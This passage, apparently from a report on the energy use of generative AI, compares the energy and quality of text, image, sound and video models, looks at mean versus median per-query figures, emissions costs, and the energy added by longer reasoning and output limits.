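OpenAI's mean energy use is 2.9 Wh per query, nearly nine times its median of 0.33 Wh, because a few demanding jobs use most of the energy. Half of all queries use 0.33 Wh or less, so together they add at most 0.165 Wh to the mean. The more demanding half therefore uses at least 94% of the electricity.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because they wanted a figure for the typical user, and a small share of prompts, those with very long texts or on models that few people use, raises the mean a great deal. The median is reasonable for someone wondering about their own chatbot use, but total energy use is the mean times the number of queries. At an assumed billion queries a day, the median would give a steady demand of about 14 megawatts, while the mean gives about 120.

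Joshi (2025), in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, had criticised technology companies for releasing only convenient figures. One example was a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, which he made without explaining how OpenAI had arrived at the figure. Chun and colleagues answered part of this criticism by describing their method and publishing the mean.

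Demanding jobs are also becoming more common. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. As such jobs multiply, the median query becomes a poorer guide to how much electricity AI uses.

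Electricity use doesn't change an individual buyer's decision much, since 2.9 Wh costs about $0.0003. It becomes a noticeable expense only in the longest jobs.

### Long agent tasks

*Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, September 2026), from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, estimates the energy sixteen open-weight models used on the Vals Index. The index is a set of long, multi-step tasks in fields such as finance, coding, healthcare and law. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had the highest score, 57%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came second, four points lower. The energy figures below are the report's estimates for the full run of 2,157 tasks, and the other columns are calculated from them.

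| Model | Score | Energy for the full run | Energy per task | Electricity per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 1,700 kWh | 788 Wh | 7.9 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53% | 140 kWh | 65 Wh | 0.6 cents |
| Difference | 4 points | 1,560 kWh | 723 Wh | 7.2 cents |

A gain of four percentage points on 2,157 tasks means about 86 more tasks solved. Each additional solved task takes about 18 kWh, as much as an average American home uses in 15 hours, and the electricity costs $1.81. V4 Flash uses about 0.12 kWh per task it solves, so each additional solved task takes roughly 150 times as much.

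The break-even rule nevertheless favours Kimi K3 in this comparison if electricity is the only cost. A failed legal or programming task can easily waste an hour of someone's work, which is worth far more than $1.81. The case is much weaker for the other energy-intensive models. V4 Flash outscored every model except Kimi K3 and used less energy than seven of the models it outscored. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max used the most energy of any model, 1,800 kWh, but scored lower than Kimi K3.

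Fowler and colleagues estimated energy use rather than measuring it on hardware. They fed each model's token and parameter counts into EcoLogits, a program that assumes typical chips and settings. EcoLogits may overestimate, since Elsworth and colleagues noted that it estimated between 1.83 and 6.95 Wh for a short answer of 50 tokens, at least seven times what they measured for the median Gemini prompt. But Fowler and colleagues counted only the tokens that the models wrote, which could make their estimates too low, because agents also use energy to read a great deal of text, including their own earlier steps. The figure of 86 tasks is also approximate, because the score is a weighted average across several benchmarks. The large gap between the two models is more reliable than the exact figure of 18 kWh.

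A week after the energy report, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash placed just above Kimi K3 in Vals AI's (2026) ranking, scoring 57.86% to 57.81%. It cost $0.30 per test, compared with $6.47 for Kimi K3. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score is 1.16 points, so the two are effectively tied. Since Kimi K3 does not lower the error rate, the break-even rule gives no reason to pay an extra $6.17 per test for it, whatever a mistake costs.

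Kimi K3 still leads on different tests from another company, Artificial Analysis. In its comparison *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)*, Kimi K3 scores 44 at $2.00 per task and V4.1 Flash scores 39 at $0.27. If one point on that index meant one more success in a hundred tasks, Kimi K3 would be worth its price once a failure cost more than about $35. Failures in many professional tasks cost more than that. A buyer who wants to follow Zellinger and Thomson's advice therefore has to find out which model is the most capable on their own kind of work, and check again when new ones appear.

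### Costs that the buyer does not pay

Zellinger and Thomson's formula includes only costs that fall on the buyer. Generating electricity also produces emissions, which harm other people, and in most places the price of electricity covers little or none of that harm. The rule can include it. If H is the harm to others per answer, the stronger model is worth using when:

(C_s − C_w) + (H_s − H_w) < λ_E × (e_w − e_s)

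Chun and colleagues put the median OpenAI query at 0.15 grams of CO₂-equivalent. Assuming a tonne of emissions does $200 of damage, the harm comes to $0.00003, about as much as the electricity costs. Elsworth and colleagues reported only 0.03 grams for the median Gemini prompt, mostly because they used an emissions rate of 94 grams per kWh, which credits Google for the clean energy it buys. Based on local grids, Google's electricity averaged 345 grams per kWh in 2024. For queries at American sites, Chun and colleagues used the emissions rate of the regional grid in the hour each query ran.

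The choice of emission factor matters more for long agent tasks. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes 640 grams per kWh for data centres that burn gas on site. At that rate, the 18 kWh for each additional task that Kimi K3 solves would produce about 11.6 kg of emissions and $2.30 of damage. Adding the cost of the electricity would bring the total to about $4.10. The damage would be about $1.25 at Google's local-grid average and about $0.34 at 94 grams per kWh.

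Including emissions therefore more than doubles the cost of an additional solved task in the worst case, but $4.10 is still little compared with the cost of an hour of a professional's time. The result changes for low-value work, such as automatic summaries that few people read, where a mistake may cost almost nothing and the people choosing the model have no reason to count the emissions.

The strain on electricity grids is harder to price per answer. A grid needs enough power stations and lines for its busiest hours, and the cost of expanding them can fall on households and other businesses. Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and will use roughly twice as much by 2030. Most of the 2024 total went to computing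 other than chatbots. The billion queries a day assumed above would use about one terawatt-hour a year at OpenAI's mean energy per query. But the strain is local, and a small share of world demand can be a large share of one region's supply. Fowler and colleagues report that Minneapolis, Denver and Seattle have temporarily restricted new data centres while they study the effects, and that seven in ten Americans oppose having one built in their area.

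## Whether models that use more energy give better output

The break-even rule weighs the cost of extra energy against the mistakes it prevents. It assumes the buyer knows which model makes fewer mistakes, but energy use is a poor guide to that, as Vals AI's comparison of Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 showed.

People often confuse two claims. The first is that many models waste energy, meaning that another model gives output at least as good for less energy. The second is that among the models on the Pareto frontier, where there is no such waste, better output takes more energy, and each further gain takes more than the last. Both can be true, so finding a lot of waste doesn't show that the best output needs little energy.

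Testing either claim requires energy and quality figures for the same models, and careful comparisons are scarce. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, screened 2,537 papers and kept 123 on saving energy in language models. They report that researchers often do not evaluate the relationship between energy, speed and accuracy consistently.

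### Text

In the largest comparison for text, Yang and Armour tested 86 open-weight models from eleven families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma. The models have 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters and were released between July 2024 and August 2026. Many can run with reasoning on or off, which made 134 configurations in total. Yang and Armour sorted these into three size classes by the memory they need, and chose a gaming GPU, a workstation GPU and a server with eight H100 chips as the reference machines for the three classes. Their main comparison covers 82 configurations.

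The researchers measured GPU energy while the models answered the benchmark questions, so a model that writes long answers uses more energy in this test, as it would in practice. They kept each machine full by queuing more requests than it would accept, and left out the first 10% and last 15% of each run, when the machine was filling up or emptying.

Each configuration has a quality score, the average of its seven benchmark scores, and an energy figure, the geometric mean of the energy used to run each benchmark once. The geometric mean of seven numbers is the seventh root of their product. Yang and Armour chose it because the coding test, which has long answers, would otherwise outweigh the other six.

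Only 21 of the 82 configurations were on the frontier for their size class. For each of the other 61, Yang and Armour looked for the most frugal alternative that scored at least as well and compared the two energy figures:

excess(m) = E(m) ÷ lowest E(k) among all configurations k with Q(k) ≥ Q(m)

In the earlier invented example, model C used 1.5 Wh and model B scored higher with 0.5 Wh, so the excess for C is 3. In the real data, the median excess was between 2.6 and 4.8, depending on the size class, and the largest was 27. *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, points out that a frontier does not distinguish a model that just misses it from a very bad choice, a weakness that the excess ratio makes up for.

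Two models that ran on the workstation GPU, one from IBM and one from Google, show how large the difference can be:

| | Granite-4.2-30B (IBM) | Gemma-4-26B-A4B (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On | Off |
| Parameters used for each token | 30 billion | About 4 billion of 26 billion |
| Average score | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| Energy per benchmark run | 1,307 Wh | 49 Wh |

Granite used almost 27 times as much energy as Gemma and scored 1.9 points lower. Part of the energy difference comes from reasoning, which typically multiplies a model's energy use by three or four. Another part comes from design, because Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, while Granite uses all of its own.

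Granite may have lost points to the output limit, which cuts off reasoning models more often. Yang and Armour tested this by recalculating every score from finished answers only. This favors models with unfinished answers, since it assumes those answers would have been right just as often and adds no energy for completing them. Reasoning configurations in this size class gained a median of 3.9 points, and a gain of that size would put Granite ahead of Gemma. Three other reasoning configurations joined the frontier, with scores of 85 to 88, but Granite did not. Every non-reasoning configuration on the frontier stayed there.

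Chance explains little of the result. Yang and Armour redrew the benchmark questions at random 2,000 times and varied the energy figures by the 7% they had seen between repeated runs. Eighteen of the 21 frontier configurations stayed on the frontier in at least 85% of the draws, and no excluded configuration joined it in more than 40%. The choice of benchmarks matters somewhat more, since only 16 of the 21 stayed when the researchers left out one of the seven benchmarks. A configuration that is wasteful on average could therefore be the right choice for a particular kind of work, such as calling software tools.

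The trade-off between energy use and quality appears at the top of each frontier. In every size class, a reasoning configuration scored highest, but a configuration without reasoning came within five points of it using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. Gaining the last few points therefore takes four to six times as much energy, which is somewhat more than the median excess that brings no gain in quality.

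On AIME, 29 configurations got at least 80% of the answers right. Among them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the least energy per correct answer, at 1.5 Wh, and GLM-4.7 with reasoning used the most, at 50 Wh. The models ran on different machines, so this 33-fold gap somewhat overstates the difference between them. Even 50 Wh of electricity costs only half a cent, which is little to pay for a better model, but the gap is a reason to check whether a model that uses less energy is equally good.

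Yang and Armour could not include closed models or open models with more than 400 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, so the study does not show how much energy it takes to produce the best available output.

### Images

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Every step runs the whole network, so energy use rises almost in proportion to the number of steps. Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this on four models and three kinds of GPU in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*. They fitted E ∝ (computation)^α, where E is energy and an α of 1 would mean exact proportion, and found values of α between 0.97 and 0.99 for three of the models on one chip.

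The settings of a single model can change its energy use 70-fold. Iyengar and colleagues ran Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters, with 10 steps at 256 × 256 pixels and measured 0.051 Wh per image. The same model used 3.58 Wh with 50 steps at 1024 × 1024 pixels and guidance, a second pass in each step that ties the picture more closely to the prompt. The extra steps multiplied energy use by 5, guidance by 2 and the larger picture by about 7. Iyengar and colleagues did not measure quality, but they note that fidelity typically rises with more steps or stronger guidance.

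Across different models, higher energy use does not consistently go with better output. Bertazzini and colleagues ran 17 diffusion models on one workstation, varying the number format, picture size and prompt length over 9,180 runs. The median energy per image ranged from 0.086 Wh for the compact LCM SSD-1B to 4.08 Wh for Lumina, a 47-fold difference. Lumina also had the worst FID. Flash SD3 had the best and was among the models that used less energy.

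Bertazzini and colleagues also calculated precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of the variety in real images that the generated ones cover. Hyper-SD, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flash SD3 did best on these measures, and all three used fairly little energy. The researchers concluded that higher image quality does not have to come with higher energy use.

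This conclusion is more reliable than the exact ranking. Lumina's developers tuned it for images of 1024 × 1024 pixels or larger, and its poor FID is largely due to the test's use of 512 × 512 images. Precision and recall come from the same small samples that make FID unreliable here. But these problems could produce the result only if they consistently favoured the models that use less energy.

There is also a good explanation for it. Flash SD3 is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3. In distillation, developers train a model to do in a few steps what the original does in many, and the default number of steps among the 17 models runs from 2 to 50 or more. Distillation works much better than simply stopping the original early, as figures for Qwen-Image in *LESA* (2026), a paper on speeding up diffusion, show:

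| Version | Computation per image (50 steps = 100) | First quality score | Second quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 100 | 1.25 | 35.59 |
| Original, a fifth of the steps | 20 | 0.94 | 34.95 |
| Distilled, 8 steps | 4.3 | 1.29 | 35.32 |

Cutting the original's steps saves 80% of the computation but lowers the first score by a quarter. The distilled version matches the original on that score and falls slightly short on the second, with about a twenty-third of the computation. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs must have differed in more than the number of steps. The distilled version used less than a third as much computation in each step. These figures are for computation, but Iyengar and colleagues' results imply that energy would fall by a similar factor.

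A model's default settings can waste energy. *SustainDiffusion* (2025) describes an automatic search for better settings for Stable Diffusion 3, which used 2.1 Wh per image by default. The settings the search found used 48% less energy on average. Among all the settings it tried, the correlation between energy use and image quality was below 0.2 and not significant.

### Sound and music

*Diffused Responsibility* compares seven models that generate sound from text, and it contains clear examples of both wasted energy and trade-offs between energy and quality. The researchers ran each model with 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps on the same GPU, using captions from two public collections of recordings, AudioCaps and Clotho. They scored the results with the Fréchet audio distance and with CLAP, which measures how well a clip matches its description.

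Energy use rose linearly with the number of steps for every model, but quality did not rise in proportion. Most of the points on the frontier had between 10 and 50 steps. The 100-step setting appeared there once, and the 150-step and 200-step settings never did. Going from 100 steps to 200 doubles the energy, and in this test some other configuration always matched the 200-step result with less energy.

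Four of the seven models (AudioLDM, AudioLDM2, Make-an-Audio and Make-an-Audio-2) had similar quality scores. AudioLDM used the least energy of the seven, and AudioLDM2 and Make-an-Audio-2 each used more than the version they replaced, with little measurable improvement in quality.

Tango was among the two most energy-intensive models, yet it was on the frontier for CLAP in both collections and for the Fréchet distance on AudioCaps. A user who cares most about matching the description has to accept its higher energy use. On Clotho, Stable Audio Open had the best Fréchet distance. The researchers think the difference arises because Tango's developers trained it partly on AudioCaps. A frontier from one kind of recording may therefore not hold for another. The study relied on automatic scores, with no listeners.

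For music, *TTM-Bench* (2026) compares open and commercial systems. Among the open systems, ACE-Step used the least energy and scored 0.517 overall. AudioLDM2 Music used more energy, 2.2 Wh per clip, but scored only 0.477. Stable Audio Open scored 0.022 higher than ACE-Step, at 0.539, but used 7.7 Wh per clip, at least 3.5 times as much energy. The best commercial systems reached 0.634, but they run on remote servers and the benchmark lists their price rather than their energy use. As with text, the energy comparison therefore leaves out the highest-scoring systems.

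### Video

Generating video takes far more energy than images, and energy use varies more among video models than among image models. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) ran seven open video models at their default settings for *Video Killed the Energy Budget*. AnimateDiff used 0.14 Wh per clip, while the larger, 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 used 415 Wh, nearly 3,000 times as much. The researchers deliberately did not assess output quality.

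Much of that gap reflects the size of the clips. AnimateDiff made 16 frames of 512 × 512 pixels in 4 steps. Wan made 81 frames of 720 × 1280 pixels, about 18 times as many pixels in total, in 50 steps. In tests on the small version of Wan, Delavande and colleagues found that energy rises with the square of the number of pixels in a clip and in proportion to the number of steps. If the same rule held between models, 18 times the pixels would take about 300 times the energy, and using 50 steps instead of 4 would multiply that by about 12, more than enough to explain the gap. Chung and colleagues found that HunyuanVideo used four times as much energy as Wan because it made 129 frames at high resolution. Comparisons of video models therefore need clips of the same size.

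Munir, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Video Diffusion via Training-Free Trajectory Routing*, measured energy and quality for clips of 81 frames at 480 × 832 pixels. They compared the large Wan 2.1 with two distilled versions, TurboDiffusion and FastVideo. They also built a hybrid that runs 30 of the 50 steps on the small Wan model (1.3 billion parameters). The consistency score below is the average of four automatic scores, for flicker, smooth motion, a stable subject and a stable background. Variety is the average visual difference between clips a model makes from the same prompt.

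| Version | Steps | GPU energy per clip | Consistency | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, large model | 50 | 110 Wh | 96.1 | 0.505 |
| Hybrid of large and small model | 50 | 56 Wh | 96.3 | 0.502 |
| TurboDiffusion | 4 | 2.3 Wh | 95.8 | 0.607 |
| FastVideo | 3 | 2.6 Wh | 97.3 | 0.271 |

FastVideo beats the original on consistency and uses about a fortieth of the energy. But its clips vary only about half as much, so it is less useful to someone who wants several different ideas from one prompt. TurboDiffusion uses even less energy and keeps the variety, but its consistency score is slightly lower.

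The consistency scores cannot settle this question. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, reports that three of the four are saturated for modern systems, so the differences between models are smaller than the measurement noise. A clip with little movement can also score well on all four. But the full VBench score, which combines sixteen aspects of quality, including the amount of movement and the match with the prompt, gives a similar result. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) reports a score of 83.62 for a distilled version of the small Wan model that runs almost 28 times faster than the 50-step original. *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* (2026) reports 83.11 for the original with 40 steps. Because the two scores come from different research groups, they show only that the versions are roughly equal.

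The hybrid is the best evidence on how much of the large model's computation is wasted. Munir and colleagues compared the two Wan models' predictions at each step and used the small model where the predictions differed least, mostly in the middle of the process. Human raters who saw clips from the hybrid and the original side by side preferred the hybrid's picture quality in 33% of comparisons and the original's in 38%, and called the rest a tie. With about 150 judgments, this difference could easily be chance. When the small model ran 40 steps instead of 30, consistency fell sharply. So the large model was unnecessary for more than half of the steps but necessary for some of the others.

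Clips made with the small model for all 50 steps had about a fifth less variety than the large model's, though their consistency scores were within 1%. Delavande and colleagues measured 90 Wh per clip for the small model and 415 Wh for the large one at the same clip size. A researcher who looked only at the consistency scores would consider most of the extra energy wasted and overlook the large model's greater variety.

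### Weak correlation across models and real gains within one

In the text study, the link between energy and accuracy is weak. For each benchmark, Yang and Armour compared a configuration's accuracy with its energy per correct answer and found rank correlations between 0.12 and 0.37, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Among configurations of nearly equal accuracy, the highest energy per correct answer was 12 to 36 times the lowest. These results do not show that extra energy has no effect on accuracy.

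Energy per correct answer is the energy for the whole benchmark divided by the number of right answers, so a configuration that gets more answers right has a lower figure for the same total energy. This lowers the correlation between accuracy and energy per correct answer, even if the more accurate models used more energy in total.

The more important reason is that models differ in how well they turn energy into quality, and those differences can hide a gain that exists inside every one of them. Here are three invented models, each with a low and a high setting:

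| Model | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 points at 4 Wh | 66 points at 16 Wh |
| Q | 68 points at 1 Wh | 74 points at 4 Wh |
| R | 74 points at 0.25 Wh | 80 points at 1 Wh |

For each model, four times the energy adds six points. Yet across all six rows the correlation between quality and the logarithm of energy is about −0.5, because the better models also happen to be the more frugal ones. The relation that Schwartz and colleagues used for diminishing returns describes this if each model m has its own starting point:

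Q = a_m + b × log E

The slope b is the gain from extra energy within a model. A correlation across models mixes b with differences in a_m, which can hide b when they are large. Someone choosing between P and R should take R. Someone who already has R must decide whether six more points are worth four times the energy, and the correlation is irrelevant to that decision.

Real models behave in a similar way within a certain range. *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* lists the VBench score of the small Wan model at three settings:

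| Steps | Energy (40 steps = 100%) | Score | Gain from the last 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 81.58 | |
| 30 | 75% | 82.90 | 1.32 |
| 40 | 100% | 83.11 | 0.21 |

The energy column is calculated on the assumption that energy is proportional to the number of steps, as Delavande and colleagues found for this model. Both increases use the same amount of energy, but the second improves output less than a sixth as much. Using more energy also gave better output in Qwen-Image, which got clearly worse with a fifth of its steps, and in the five versions of WaveFlow, whose likelihood scores rose with size and energy.

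Using more energy within one model improves the output only up to a point, and developers' default settings can be past that point. The sound models gained nothing useful beyond about 100 steps, and the search in *SustainDiffusion* halved an image model's energy use without a matching loss of quality.

The starting point a_m depends mostly on decisions the developer made before anyone used the model, such as its design, its training data and whether to distil it. Yang and Armour compared 30 pairs of models, each made up of a model and its successor of the same size. Among successors that ran without reasoning, the median gain was 7.6 points, with about the same inference energy. Few of the models dated from before mid-2025, so this may not be a lasting trend. The comparison still shows that quality can rise a good deal without more energy per answer, although these figures leave out the energy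 developers used to train the better model.

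## What longer reasoning adds for the energy it uses

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off separates the effect of the extra energy from that of the developer's earlier work, because the parameters and machine stay the same and only the amount the model writes before its final answer changes.

### Reasoning on and off

Yang and Armour had 44 such pairs among their open-weight models. Turning reasoning on multiplied the energy for a full run of the benchmarks by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, or roughly 2.4 points for each doubling of energy. In eight of the 44 pairs, reasoning used more energy and lowered the score.

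The gain varied by model family but not detectably by machine. NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, and Z.ai's GLM models gained 12.0. Alibaba's Qwen models lost a median of 0.7 points, and all eight pairs that scored lower with reasoning were Qwen models. Models that scored higher without reasoning also tended to gain less (rank correlation −0.69), partly because a model that already scores 85 cannot gain 20 points.

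Other measurements of the energy multiplier vary widely. Fortune (2025) reported on the AI Energy Score project, which tested 40 open models on 1,000 prompts and found that reasoning took 30 times as much energy on average. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025) compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had retrained to reason. The reasoning versions used 3.7 times as much energy on mathematics and 10.4 times as much on coding. On one coding test, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used 97 times as much.

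The factor by which reasoning multiplies energy use depends mostly on how long the answer would have been without it. If a model normally answers in 200 tokens, 5,000 tokens of reasoning make the output 26 times as long. If it already writes 2,000 tokens of working, the same reasoning makes the output 3.5 times as long. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3.8-27B on AIME problems. The model wrote about 6,000 tokens per problem with reasoning off and 10,500 with it on, so energy rose by 75%. A single multiplier such as 3.7 or 30 is therefore a poor guide to the energy used for a particular kind of question.

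### The output limit

Many of the Qwen losses came from the limit on output length. In the four Qwen configurations that lost the most, between 25% and 62% of answers hit the limit. These four reached 78 to 88 points in an optimistic recalculation that counted only finished answers.

An answer cut off at the token limit is the worst outcome for energy use, because the model has used all the tokens allowed and usually gets no credit. Raising the limit lets the model finish some of these answers correctly, but the others run on for longer. Yang and Armour measured this tradeoff by rerunning four reasoning configurations with limits from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Raising the limit above the main study's 32,000 tokens added 7 to 25 points on the 2026 AIME problems and 6 to 21 points on a coding test, and used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy.

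The return on the last doubling, from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, differed enormously:

| Model | Extra energy per extra AIME point | Extra energy per extra coding point |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 1 Wh | 5 Wh |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 239 Wh | 1,869 Wh |

Some of the gap between the two models reflects their size. Nemotron uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and ran on one gaming GPU, while GLM uses 18 billion and ran on eight H100 chips. One percentage point on a 30-problem test is about a third of a problem, so if the figures cover one run through the test, as the study's other energy figures do, GLM used roughly 800 Wh for each additional problem solved and Nemotron about 3 Wh. At $0.10 per kWh, 800 Wh costs 8 cents, so even GLM's last doubling may be worthwhile for someone who badly needs the answer.

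The token limit can also change which model looks best. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest AIME score of the four at 32,000 tokens and the highest at the largest limit.

### Why late tokens take more energy

Raising the limit takes a lot of energy partly because tokens late in an answer use more energy than early ones. In the same runs, energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high in the last 8,000-token stretch as in the first.

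Requests in a batch share each reading of the model's parameters, but the chip must read each one's stored record of earlier text (the KV cache) separately. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, express the data behind each new token as:

data per token ≈ W ÷ B + k × L

W is the size of the parameters, B is the number of requests running together, k is the storage each earlier token needs, and L is the length of the text so far. The full formula adds the time each token takes and a fixed amount per token. After calibration for each model and machine, its predictions were within 3.73% of measured energy.

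As an answer grows, L rises and so does the second term. The first term rises too, because longer records take up memory and fewer requests fit. Take an invented model with 60 GB of parameters, 36 GB of memory left over for records, and 0.25 MB of storage per token:

| Length of each text | Memory per request | Requests that fit | Share of parameters read | Own record read | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
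| 2,000 tokens | 0.5 GB | 72 | 0.83 GB | 0.5 GB | 1.33 GB |
| 8,000 tokens | 2 GB | 18 | 3.33 GB | 2 GB | 5.33 GB |

When memory is full, a text four times as long requires reading four times as much data from memory per token. Energy per token rises less than fourfold, because some of the work for each token does not depend on the text's length.

Yang and Armour's server records fit this account. The memory for stored text stayed nearly full while the number of running requests fell to 19–37% of its starting level. The chips still drew 78–94% of their initial power but produced far fewer tokens. If power falls to 90% and output to 25% of their initial levels, each token takes 3.6 times as much energy.

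In Chung and colleagues' figures for Qwen 3 32B, reasoning problems took 2.1 times as much energy per token as ordinary chat when each task ran with as many requests as would fit. With 128 requests running in both cases, the ratio was 1.5, so the larger chat batches account for the remaining factor of about 1.4. This division is approximate because the two tasks also had different prompts.

If sharing work across requests matters this much, the rise in energy per token should nearly disappear when a machine handles one request at a time, because it must then read all the parameters for every token. Luo and colleagues tested this with a model that has about 52 GB of parameters, and its energy per token differed by less than 0.4% with reasoning on and off. Energy per token was high even without reasoning, at about 30 joules for the whole server.

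The growing record of earlier tokens can still raise energy use per token when the batch size does not change. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), researchers kept 16 requests running on one chip and made Llama 3.1 8B write answers of fixed length. Energy per token rose from 0.55 joules for 128-token answers to 2.36 joules for 8,192-token answers. The rise is probably smaller on commercial servers, because the researchers used basic software, and a faster method of reading the record halved the energy in one of their tests with long inputs.

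The cost of reading the record adds up over the whole answer. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives the number of stored entries the chip must read for a prompt of P tokens and an answer of N tokens:

N × P + N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

With a 100-token prompt, a 1,000-token answer needs about 0.6 million reads, and a 10,000-token answer needs about 51 million, 85 times as many. Total energy grows more slowly than the number of reads because the rest of the work grows in proportion to length.

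Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined their energy formula with another group's accuracy results to show how this affects the accuracy that reasoning adds for the energy it uses. The table gives their figures for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on the 2024 AIME. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Tokens written | Accuracy | Estimated energy per problem | Extra energy per extra correct answer |
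|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 0.5 Wh |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 1.1 Wh |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 J | 1.7 Wh |
| 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 J | 2.8 Wh |

Accuracy rises steadily with longer reasoning, but each additional correct answer takes more energy than the one before. Accuracy per joule is highest at 4,063 tokens, but few people would want to stop there because the model gets only one problem in seven right. The energy figures are estimates, and Luo and colleagues' flat measurements suggest that these estimates may overstate the rise in energy for a model running alone.

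### A small model that reasons or a large one that answers directly

Reasoning can also substitute for model size. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Jin and colleagues found that the reasoning version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 83.2% right using 135 Wh. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model got 45.7% right using 425 Wh. Raising the limit on output length didn't get the ordinary models past 48.3%.

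Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When prompted to reason step by step in up to 512 tokens, it used 120 to 150 times as much energy as when it answered directly. When both models answered directly, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters used only 35–65% more energy than the small one and scored higher in all eight subject areas. In mathematics, reasoning raised the small model's score from 11% to 31%, but the larger model scored 39% without it.

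The results are compatible once the length of the answers comes in. If N is the number of tokens each model writes and e is its average energy per token, the small model uses less energy when:

N_small ÷ N_large < e_large ÷ e_small

If the large model uses ten times as much energy per token, the small one can write up to ten times as many tokens without using more energy overall. Wilhelm and colleagues' large model only had to write one letter, so any worked answer from the small model was bound to use far more tokens. Jin and colleagues' ordinary models typically wrote about 200 tokens, which left more room for a longer answer within the same energy.

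Both comparisons use a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues say their ordinary models, including the 32-billion-parameter one, lacked the later training that teaches a model to refine its answers. Wilhelm and colleagues' small model was prompted to give steps but, unlike the DeepSeek versions, had no special training in reasoning. Its 11% in mathematics is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that something other than poor reasoning lowered the score.

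In Jin and colleagues' coding tests, moving from the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one raised accuracy by 16.8 points and cut energy per question by 40%. Adding reasoning to the small model raised accuracy by about as much, 17.3 points, but used 57% more energy. Reasoning had the advantage only at higher accuracy, where making the ordinary models larger helped little. Reasoning did not help on common-sense and factual questions, but the reasoning models used only 8% more energy than the others there, so they can hardly have reasoned at length.

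Ordinary models have improved greatly since then. In Yang and Armour's main comparison of 2026 models and their predecessors, 15 of the 40 configurations without reasoning were on the Pareto frontier, compared with 6 of the 42 with reasoning. For someone who wants a good score for little energy, a strong recent model that answers directly is usually the first option to consider.

Another way to use more effort is to have a model answer several times and take the most common answer. Jin and colleagues tried this with five attempts, which used two to nearly five times as much energy and gained little. Voting reinforces the answer a model already tends to give, so it can lower accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the wrong answers agree with one another, a majority of five is right 84% of the time when each attempt is right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time when each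 attempt is right 40% of the time.

### Where the extra effort pays

Longer reasoning can correct wrong answers but can also spoil right ones, so its value depends on the net gain in right answers. The marginal energy, meaning the extra energy used per additional right answer, is the extra energy per question divided by the rise in the share of right answers.

The August 2026 *Characterization* study limited reasoning to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens and measured the chip's energy use for every answer. The questions came from MATH-500 and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table compares its results at the shortest and longest limits on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained to reason.

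| Model and test | Accuracy at 64 tokens | Accuracy at 1,024 tokens | Energy multiplier | Extra energy per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 26.0% | 68.8% | 7.4 | 1.3 Wh |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 90.0% | 94.0% | 4.3 | 6.2 Wh |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mathematics | 5.6% | 13.4% | 3.7 | 7.3 Wh |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, science | 28.0% | 78.3% | 3.0 | 0.8 Wh |

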